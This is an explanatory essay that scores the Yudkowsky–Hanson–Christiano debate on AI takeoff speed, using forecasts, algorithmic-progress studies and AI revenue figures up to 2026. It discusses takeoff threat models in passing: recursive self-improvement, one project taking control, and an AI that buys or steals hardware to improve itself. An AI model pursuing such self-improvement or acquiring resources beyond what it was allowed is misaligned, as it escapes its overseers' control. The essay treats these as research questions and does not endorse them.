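# Who was right about AI takeoff? Published verdicts from 2023 to 2026

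## What the two sides predicted before 2022

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about what that period will look like. Gradualists expect AI to transform the economy visibly, over years, before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Defenders of the discontinuity view expect the decisive gain in ability to come suddenly, with little warning from the effects of earlier systems. Their main representative has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The economist Robin Hanson argued the gradualist side against him in 2008. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), took up that side in 2018.

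The disagreement has practical consequences. If takeoff is gradual, people will have time to test weaker systems and involve governments, and competition among many firms and states will shape the outcome. If it is sudden, researchers will have to solve the technical safety problems beforehand, without trial and error, and a single project may end up in control.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008 to 2013

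Yudkowsky and Hanson first debated AI takeoff in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a fast and local rise in capability, which he called "FOOM". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and by "local" he meant inside one project while the rest of the world went on as before. The rise would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander, who had followed the debate as a reader, remembers a looser claim of anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts the clock. A two-year takeoff would therefore fit the claim as Alexander remembers it, but not the stricter definition.

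Hanson expected AI takeoff to resemble the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Many people would invent and improve technologies over decades, and each invention would give the next inventor a place to start, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad. The world would change, but nobody could name the day it happened. Growth would be spread across the whole economy, and no single project would leave everyone else behind. Hanson also thought that the first human-level machines would be uploads, human brains copied into software. Machine learning then advanced much faster than brain uploading, and by 2022 Alexander thought this had probably made Hanson's position less relevant.

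Yudkowsky put his case in more economic terms in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In it, he disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's expectation that computing power would go on doubling at its usual pace even after machines surpassed people. Yudkowsky imagined minds running a million times as fast as human ones, which would live through the span from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in 20.9 hours. He asked why such minds would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. He argued that the historical doubling time depended on how much human thought went into the problem, and he saw no reason for it to hold once the thinkers changed. He repeated this objection throughout his later writing against extending past trends into takeoff.

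### Christiano's test

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (24 February 2018), Christiano thought the two sides mostly agreed about what a superintelligent AI could do and disagreed about the years before one existed. His central claim was that weaker systems would change the world first, so "incredibly powerful AI will emerge in a world where crazy stuff is already happening".

To make the claim checkable, he defined a slow takeoff as one with "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output was then doubling about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would mean the world economy growing several times faster than anyone alive has seen.

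The argument for expecting a slow takeoff is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would have nearly the same effect on growth and military power. Christiano also made the argument in terms of investment. If an investor could profitably raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, another investor could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and collected the profits in between.

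The label "slow" has misled many readers. Christiano meant that the last stretch before superintelligence would be slow compared with a discontinuous takeoff. For any given date at which superintelligence becomes possible, he expected an economic upheaval in the years before it, while proponents of a discontinuity expected those years to look ordinary. So a slow takeoff, on his definition, means that AI has a larger impact on the world sooner.

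Yudkowsky thought this presentation unfair when he went through the essay in 2021. He objected that the date is not fixed, because it depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from the present. His claim and the essay's are both correct, because the essay counts back from the date and he counts forward from the present. Yudkowsky also rejected the essay's description of his side as expecting growth to jump from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. In his own main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

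Christiano conceded that the comparison of chimpanzees with humans was the best case for a break. In Alexander's retelling, the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that natural selection had never favored chimpanzees for doing science or accumulating culture, so a large, easy improvement could go unused for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, select directly for usefulness and will take any easy improvement as soon as they find it. Alexander found this persuasive enough to put little weight on the analogy. Christiano's answer does not address one part of Yudkowsky's argument, however. Whatever selection favored, the human case is evidence that some small changes in design produce a very wide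 range of abilities, and AI developers might come across one of them.

Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission triggers 0.999 further fissions on average, but grows without limit at 1.001. He argued that a tiny difference in design can make a huge difference in output, and that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour. Alexander doubted the comparison because he saw nothing in AI research that corresponds to the neutrons a pile loses. He thought a weak form of self-improvement was already happening, because programmers doing AI research had begun to use Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model.

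### The conversations of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued directly on Discord in September 2021, and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined the later sessions. The transcripts came out that November. The two men spent much of the discussion working out where they disagreed, with Cotra's help. Both accepted that an AI able to make itself superintelligent in two years would exist before one able to do so in two hours. Christiano thought the slower system would come years earlier. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be much shorter, because a system below some threshold would never reach superintelligence, while one just above it might already need little time.

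Christiano was willing to describe the years in between. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and a large speed-up of programming well before the end. Codex might be worth under $10 million a year at first, then double in value annually. Spending on AI research and development, which he put at around $10 billion a year in 2021, would climb into the trillions, and AI revenues probably would too. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. He also volunteered that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its high markup on processors.

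Yudkowsky mostly declined to give numbers, saying he did not know much about the period before the final stage. He expected AI to have little economic effect in that period because he thought regulation blocks most of what smarter machines could contribute. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but approval takes much longer. A company might build a car that drives itself safely and still wait years for permission to sell it. Yudkowsky said, in earnest, that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car. This makes his forecast hard to test with economic data, because a small effect on output would be equally consistent with his view and with AI that is not very capable yet.

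Yudkowsky did commit himself on some points. When Christiano first described trillions in investment, Yudkowsky called it "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. A week later he said, more cautiously, that a single project costing over $50 billion would be a weak sign that Christiano was right, and that spending near $10 trillion would be a strong one. Growth of 10 percent that clearly came from AI would also count for Christiano. Christiano said it would be evidence for Yudkowsky if AI looked very capable yet added little value, if the AI industry grew slowly, or if performance broke sharply away from the curves that relate it to model size.

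They also disagreed about what the next language models would need. Both thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did not really understand what was going on. Christiano expected this problem to fade with larger models and modest changes to training, while Yudkowsky expected it to fade only after a large architectural innovation. Christiano listed candidate innovations for Yudkowsky to sort into large and small, and it turned out that researchers were already trying large ones every year, mostly with small results. The two still disagreed afterward, but they did not turn their disagreement into a forecast.

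### Straight lines in hindsight

Yudkowsky's more general complaint was that "trend lines permit anything". After any surprise, he said, someone can find a quantity that had been rising smoothly and claim that nothing unusual happened. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The IQ grows at the same rate throughout, but nobody at the time is plotting the right quantity.

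The case they argued over was the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Yudkowsky thought this should have shocked anyone who believed in smooth progress. Christiano pointed to a 2014 chart showing that Go programs had gained about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year for decades. He first estimated that DeepMind's best later system was five or six years ahead of that trend, then recalculated and got about ten. He explained the jump by the sudden arrival of a large laboratory in a field where a single programmer could hold the record, and he expected such jumps to become rare once billions of dollars were being spent on every improvement. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked the stone as the unit because it made the line look straight. The chart was made before AlphaGo's win, which is evidence against that suspicion. Still, a ten-year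 lead is a large departure by Christiano's own measure, and his explanation implies that breaks do occur where few people are working.

A similar exchange followed about language models. The commenter Matthew Barnett observed that successive GPT models had stayed close to an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text. Another writer, Gwern, answered that nobody could have told from the score which abilities would appear at which point. Christiano replied by offering to forecast any quantity Yudkowsky chose, such as jobs done, money earned, or any benchmark then in use. This is a fair answer to the charge of hindsight, since a forecast made in advance can turn out wrong, but it does not help with abilities that nobody has yet thought to measure.

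### The search for a bet

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost anything. He proposed bets on the economic value of language models after two, five and ten years, benchmark scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries and the price of computing, and invited Yudkowsky to name other topics. He was irritated by the suggestion that events kept surprising people who reasoned as he did. He argued that if the two methods gave the same forecasts for everything before the end, neither could claim a better record.

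Yudkowsky had some reason to hesitate over a bet. For the next few years he would extend existing trends just as Christiano did. He believed that some trends would break upward but could not say which; in 2015 he would not have known to pick Go. He wanted a bet at long odds that covered many trends at once, and suspected that Christiano would offer only the market odds. Christiano answered that they had a bet as soon as Yudkowsky gave him any way to quantify how much broke upward, but Yudkowsky then said that he might not take such a bet himself. Cotra suggested betting on several benchmarks at once, including a set of competition mathematics problems, but Yudkowsky hesitated in case Christiano's number matched his own. Alexander summed up the problem by remarking that "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Christiano could collect if the economy boomed, but nobody would be left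 to settle a bet on sudden catastrophe.

About three months after the first conversations, they found one event to which they assigned different probabilities. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander could not quite see how this related to the rest of the dispute, but he advised readers to move a little toward Yudkowsky's view if it happened.

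The usual measure of how much an observation favors one view over another is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one view than under the other. Christiano sketched the kind of bet he wanted in these terms. Suppose Yudkowsky gives some surprising development a 20 percent chance and Christiano gives it 5 percent. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 20 to 5, or 4 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. If it does not, the ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1 in Christiano's favor. If five such developments all fail to happen, and the questions are independent, the combined ratio is about 2.4 to 1 in Christiano's favor. It takes eight to cancel a single surprise. An observer who began at one chance in three for Yudkowsky's view would move to two in three after one surprise. Where both men give the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the outcome favors neither,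 however dramatic it is. Yudkowsky used the same idea when he guessed that Christiano's view predicted $10 trillion of AI spending perhaps 20 times more strongly than his own did.

Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff a one in three chance, which Alexander learned only by talking to him. In a comment thread of the period, Christiano put it at about 30 percent, with 10 to 20 percent on the more extreme world that Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky was much surer of his side, and thought it "massively overdetermined" that there would be no four-year doubling. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version 69 percent after the debate, about four points less than before. In a small reader survey on a nine-point scale, where 9 meant strong agreement with Yudkowsky, the median moved from 5 to 7 after readers had seen new arguments but no new evidence about AI.

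### Three separate questions

People who later scored these predictions often ran together three things that can vary independently: when powerful AI arrives, how fast the last stretch goes, and whether the curve has a break in it. A textbook chapter, CeSIA's *Takeoff*, separates the arrival date (the "timeline") from takeoff speed, and lists continuity as a further factor alongside speed. Writers on the subject had by then begun to talk about continuous and discontinuous progress where they used to say slow and fast, according to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*

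The change in wording helps because a curve can be both smooth and very steep. In a later essay, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares such a curve to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than its neighbor but nobody would want to ski down. The essay describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Christiano had sketched something similar in 2021. AI output might double in one year, then in another year, and then, once AI overtook human researchers as the source of progress, in six months and then three. No system in that sequence is far ahead of the one before it, but the whole sequence ends soon after AI overtakes human researchers.

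The arrival date also affects the output-doubling test. For the world economy to double in four years, firms need time to adopt weaker AI on a huge scale. If stronger systems follow within a year or two, the test can indicate a fast takeoff even though every step in ability was small. Yudkowsky asked Christiano in 2021 whether his prediction would change if everything came to a head in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that some important assumptions behind the prediction would then have failed, and that he would have little confidence in it.

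## The 2023 review of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked the smaller predictions that Hanson and Yudkowsky had made in their 2008 debate about how developers would build AI systems and what would make those systems better. Nobody could yet score the debate's main claims, because they concern a stage that AI had not reached. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better on the smaller predictions, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a large lead for Hanson, depending on how one weighs the topics.

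The review covers a single PDF of about 700 pages, which contains the 2008 blog posts, a live debate from 2011, and both men's summaries, up to 2013. Fixing the text in advance made it harder to pick out only someone's best or worst guesses, and each debater served as a baseline for the other. 1a3orn kept only predictions on which strong evidence had since come in, and preferred those that the text affirms more than once. 1a3orn then asked whether the following years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky, which is an informal version of the likelihood ratio, without numbers.

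The review leaves out Yudkowsky's most distinctive claims, which are about the final period before superintelligence, because no evidence on them existed yet. It therefore measures how well he and Hanson understood AI in general, and it bears on takeoff only where a smaller prediction supported a larger one.

### Cyc and brain emulation

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's project to write down human knowledge by hand as a huge database of logical statements. Hanson thought the approach promising. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program, Eurisko, that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge, and Hanson found it reasonable for programmers to supply that knowledge first. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in such a system with a random symbol and seeing what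 the system could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc would keep only some simple mathematics.

Language models now outperform Cyc at nearly everything and do not need its database. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or content in the wrong format. 1a3orn notes that one could still defend the original prediction, since the company behind Cyc has customers and its software can show how it reached a conclusion. The surprise test avoids such arguments because it does not require a prediction to be strictly false.

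Yudkowsky also did better in expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations ("uploads"), which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first. 1a3orn counts this as a small point because both men had given very wide ranges for when each technology would arrive.

### Sharing between AI systems

Two of Hanson's wins concern whether takeoff would be local. If AI systems can easily trade what they have learned, or if improving one helps the others, progress spreads and it is harder for a single project to pull far ahead.

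Yudkowsky thought such trade unlikely because the AI projects of 2008 used so many different designs that just setting up a common language between two of them would have been an immense job. He expected trouble even between systems of the same design. Two of them might each form a concept of an apple and build further concepts on it, and their thoughts would then be "written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many forms, as when some cars ran on steam, and then settle on one that later seems obvious. He expected AI to do the same, which would make sharing easier.

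By 2023 AI had settled on a common approach. Most leading systems were neural networks, and a large share of them used one design, the Transformer, introduced in 2017. 1a3orn adds that developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can adapt a language model to handle images, or merge two image generators that share an ancestor by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

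Some readers of the review would have given this point to Yudkowsky. One said that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse nothing, which ought to surprise anyone who believed Hanson. Another objected that averaging weights works only when two networks share a starting point and early training. If two language models have learned different facts, nobody can easily combine them into one that retains both. Defenders of the review's verdict pointed to research on joining separate networks, and to hobbyists who train small models on text generated by GPT-4. Hanson was right that designs would converge, which was the basis of his argument, but by 2023 the trade in learned content that he expected to follow was much narrower than he had suggested.

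1a3orn is more confident that improvements spread between projects. A better Transformer would help with speech recognition, image recognition and language at once, and better chips help everyone who can buy them. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could modify its own code far more easily than it could sell the modification to an AI with different code. He softened this in 2011, after noting that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques. One reader suspected that the review had misunderstood Yudkowsky. The objection has some merit, because his passage is about an AI that changes itself, which had hardly happened by 2023, and he tied it to a world in which every project has its own incompatible design. Designs did not stay incompatible, so Hanson deserves the credit. But convergence on one design explains both of these wins, so counting them separately overstates his lead.

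### Compute and algorithms

Hanson's remaining win is on whether AI progress depends mainly on better algorithms or on more compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run a system. Yudkowsky's picture of takeoff relied on algorithms. If better algorithms are what separates weak AI from superhuman AI, a program on an ordinary basement computer could discover them and improve overnight. A program that also needed a lot of hardware would have to buy, steal or build it, which would take time and be easier to notice.

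Throughout the debate, Yudkowsky ranked the quality of minds above their size and speed, and size and speed above their number. He attributed most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to algorithms rather than brain size. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human one. Hanson wrote less on the subject, but he thought that AI advances when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved only small credit for recent successes.

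1a3orn thinks Hanson's phrase describes almost exactly how modern AI began. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded less because of any new algorithm than because graphics processors let its makers train a much larger network than before in a week. From 2012 to 2020, the compute used in machine learning projects doubled every six months, growing about 65,000-fold. Even Keen Technologies, a startup that tries to use little compute, needs machines that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputers in 2008.

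In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky has since attributed the reliance on compute to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to a basic fact about computer science. That may be true, but it doesn't excuse the prediction, because anyone forecasting AI progress has to allow for the abilities of the people doing the research.

One reader of the review defended Yudkowsky with a thought experiment. If someone had sent modern AI chips back to 2008, researchers might eventually have invented the Transformer. If someone had instead sent back the paper that introduced it, researchers would have gotten far on their existing hardware and then had a reason to buy more. Another reader pointed out that a laptop can run a trained language model, so thinking may take little compute even if learning takes a lot. A third replied that the models small enough for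 a laptop were much worse than GPT-4 and could not keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind.

1a3orn still thought algorithms mattered, and that by 2023 finding the right algorithms and data was probably a bigger obstacle than compute for companies that already had enormous amounts of it, such as OpenAI and Google.

### Three unclear cases

1a3orn left three more disputes undecided because the outcome depends on how one reads the debaters. One is how much AI needs the knowledge that people have accumulated. Hanson thought this knowledge was what made modern humans so powerful. He argued that even people with better-designed brains would lose to the rest of us if they had to start alone in a forest. Yudkowsky thought the right architecture could do without much of it. He later cited AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, which became superhuman at Go without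 studying human games. Hanson called this a very small piece of evidence because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without such knowledge. 1a3orn adds that DeepMind's later StarCraft II program needed human games to get started, and that GPT-4 and similar models learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written. If such models matter more for general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does, Hanson earns part of a point.

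Yudkowsky has claimed a much bigger victory on generality. He told Ngo that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains, which would mean that something like GPT-3 should not exist. Yudkowsky remembered replying in the debate that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". He said GPT-3 turned out to be simpler in design and more general than even he had argued for, which put reality "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the axis between him and Hanson.

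1a3orn searched the PDF for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but could not find this argument in the debate. The nearest match is a claim that human-level AI will work across domains, because doing even one job, such as biology research, as well as a person would take a whole mind, which could learn other jobs too. That is a prediction about breadth, and it leaves open whether the design would be simple. Yudkowsky may well have held the view at the time or argued it elsewhere, but he cannot get credit for predicting it in this debate if a careful reader could not find it there.

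One commenter thought the review was too lenient on Hanson. The commenter argued that Hanson admired Cyc because he believed intelligence would need a lot of custom engineering for different skills, and that on this view, simply making a single network larger should not have worked at all. The passages on Cyc support this objection. They suggest that Hanson's mistake extended beyond one company's prospects to his whole idea of how AI would come about. Yudkowsky therefore has good grounds for saying that Hanson was wrong about generality, even though Yudkowsky's own prediction is missing.

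The other undecided dispute is whether AI would come from a few large insights or many small ones. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights would take AI from below human level to above it, and that perhaps only one or two would be important. Hanson expected thousands of small ones from a large community of builders. 1a3orn leaned toward Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter replied that the key idea of the Transformer was very simple and that GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with a lot more compute. The commenter was willing to bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new insights.

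1a3orn also concluded that Hanson's method had worked better. Hanson had relied on economic ideas that had already yielded successful predictions elsewhere, while Yudkowsky had extrapolated from his own explanations of the past, such as the evolution of the human brain. Some readers disagreed. One went back to the debate and thought Yudkowsky came off better overall, since the rest of his case could survive his clear mistake in dismissing large neural networks. Another compared both debaters to astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that people will later interpret as correct predictions. That comparison fits the undecided disputes better than the one about compute, where the two men plainly expected different things.

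### Algorithmic progress since 2023

The review's judgment on compute matters most for takeoff, and it is also the one with the most new evidence. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer training method needs to match an older one's performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. Over roughly the same period, training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, compared with a little over four for algorithms. These figures support Hanson and contradict a commenter who had objected to the review because algorithms were, in the commenter's view, already outpacing compute.

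Later estimates are more favorable to Yudkowsky. In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places many benchmarks and models on a single scale to compare systems that never took the same test. They found algorithmic efficiency rising about sixfold a year. Training compute for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that rate still held, algorithms had become a larger contributor than compute.

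*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, gives a far higher estimate of algorithmic progress, 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of ability, and includes training after a model's first stage. A critic answered that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produce most of the effect. Their makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later developers could match them with much less compute. Without those two models, the critic expected a result similar to the older estimates. The high figure may fairly describe how fast latecomers can catch up with leaders that used compute inefficiently, but it is a poor guide to how fast the leaders' own algorithms improve.

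The strongest statement for algorithms came from Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. The commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this describes most of the models, not all, so the strongest ones could have used more.

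Kaplan's figures include a case in which ability rose without any improvement in pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well after pretraining. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the example does not cleanly separate better methods from more compute.

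Kaplan also wrote that compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, explains that companies still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, even if no single training run is especially large. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) uses a simple model of this dependence, where software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the labor alone then speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. The exponents are assumptions, but the reasoning behind them is hard to dispute, since researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

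### Gains that depend on scale

Compute may also determine how much a new algorithm helps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the factor of 22,000 to particular inventions. They started with a small modern Transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the Transformer itself, gave a gain of about 8 over the LSTM, the standard type of network for text before 2017. Generous allowances for untested inventions raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

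Earlier estimates had treated the gain from an algorithm as one fixed number. Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with compute, and trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with performance. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. The other large contribution was a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text, which gave a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct.

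On this evidence, the paper in the thought experiment about 2008 would have been useful but not transformative at first. On small machines, all the improvements together would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 100, and the larger benefits would have required larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. They considered a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same refinement, known as mixture of experts. Algorithmic efficiency in the series improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but when measured against ordinary Transformers it doesn't improve after an initial doubling, because only the compute has grown.

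The result has weaknesses. The largest networks in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extending a fitted curve across several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the curve's slope would change the factor considerably. The inventions studied also stop in 2023, before reinforcement learning became central. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used statistics on past models, instead found that changes in how performance scales with compute seemed to have contributed very little. The scaling experiments are more direct evidence on the LSTM and the Transformer because they compare the two under the same conditions, but nobody has repeated them near frontier scale.

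*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two formulas to show how much the value of better algorithms could depend on compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling A always doubles capability. In an extreme alternative, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing without more compute. Under this formula, an AI that discovered brilliant algorithms in a basement would need more compute to get their full benefit.

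The same paper offers an explanation that is more favorable to Yudkowsky. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such algorithms. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for and found others.

It is also unclear how much the problem affects recent figures such as Anthropic's. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that a company comparing this year's methods with last year's will be only slightly misled, because its compute has not grown much in between. In his invented example, a new model uses 3 × 10^25 operations to do what would have taken 10^26 with last year's algorithms, a gain of about 3.3. If the company tested the new algorithms at last year's scale of 10^25 operations, it might measure a gain of 2.5. This correction is much smaller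 than the one for a comparison between 2012 and 2023. Davidson asks companies to publish the real numbers.

### Whether the call on compute still stands

One of the two claims in Yudkowsky's 2008 position was that AI does not need great quantities of compute, and later evidence has made this look worse. A computer doing 100 billion operations a second, which is generous for a 2008 desktop, would take about 30 million years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A run a hundred times smaller would take 300,000 years. His desktop estimate was for running a mind, which takes far less compute than training one, but the AI he imagined in a basement would also have had to make its discoveries on the hardware it had.

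His other claim, that algorithms matter more than compute, has held up better than the 2023 review suggested, and if Kaplan is right, it describes the last few years well. The study by Gundlach and colleagues also supports him on the number of insights, because the switch to the Transformer alone accounts for 72 percent of the gains they reconstructed. That would have surprised someone who accepted Hanson's view that new architecture deserved little credit. Over the whole period since 2008, though, a believer in Yudkowsky would still have been more surprised, because the algorithms came from organizations with huge computing budgets and seem to have helped largely because of those budgets. 1a3orn's verdict on the debate still holds, but it no longer describes what is driving AI progress.

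The difference matters for takeoff because the largest AI companies already own the hardware. Better algorithms could improve their systems quickly without new chips, at least for a while. That improvement would be more local than Hanson expected, although it would start in some of the world's largest data centers rather than in a basement.

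## AI revenue, investment and economic growth

The review of the 2008 debate could not score the main question, partly because neither man had named a measure that would provide early evidence. In a 2023 forum comment, Christiano proposed using the amount of money AI earns before takeoff. This measure has favored him, since the two leading AI companies now earn more than a hundred times what he estimated for the whole field that year. But his 2018 test depends on world output, which still grows by only about 3 percent a year.

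### Christiano's revenue calculation

Gradualists expect AI revenue to rise through every smaller amount to tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Defenders of the discontinuity view expect less revenue before the jump, but they had not said how much less, so Christiano made a deliberately vague guess for them. He guessed that the jump could come when AI earns anywhere from $10 million a year, which he pictured as ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just short of the gradualist figure. He spread the probability evenly over the six factors of ten in that range, so a jump between $10 million and $100 million would be as likely as one between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

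Let x be AI revenue in dollars per year. Under this assumption, the probability that the jump comes before revenue reaches x is

F = (log₁₀ x − 7) / 6

where 7 is the logarithm of $10 million and 6 is the number of factors of ten in the range. If revenue reaches x and no jump has happened, someone who holds the discontinuity view has seen an outcome to which that view gave a probability of 1 − F. A gradualist gave the same outcome a probability close to 1. The likelihood ratio in favor of gradualism is therefore 1/(1 − F).

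Christiano guessed that large, general AI models would earn about $1 billion in 2023. At that level F is one third and the ratio is 1.5. At $100 billion F is two thirds and the ratio is 3. A ratio of 3 is moderate evidence. It would move a person who started at even odds to 75 percent confidence in gradualism, but a person who began 99.9 percent sure of a discontinuity would still be 99.7 percent sure. Christiano did not claim that this evidence settled the argument, but he complained that Yudkowsky and others were not acknowledging it as evidence at all.

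### Revenue from 2023 to 2026

Christiano expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. It did so in 2025. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) tracked the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic for the research group Epoch AI. They put it at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. These figures are run rates, which extend recent revenue over a full year. They note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year, and that these two together more than quadrupled theirs in 2025.

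Revenue growth surprised even forecasters who already took AI seriously. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who had joined the 2021 conversations, predicted that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025. The forecasting group Sage, which ran the survey, later put the result at $30.5 billion. Cotra had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the same survey, so general caution about AI does not explain the error. The survey's starting figure of $4.5 billion was probably too low, which may explain part of the error. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion.

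Revenue has already passed that. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion in a filing covered by Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. Together they total $131 billion, which raises the ratio to 3.2.

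The result depends on the range Christiano chose for the other side. Later in the discussion, he accepted that AI revenue would not strictly refute a fast takeoff until it reached about $100 trillion, and he offered to move the upper end of the range to that figure. With that change, the range covers seven factors of ten and the ratios are lower.

| AI revenue per year | Ratio with an upper end of $10 trillion | Ratio with an upper end of $100 trillion |
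|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's estimate for 2023) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $30.5 billion (end of 2025) | 2.4 | 2.0 |
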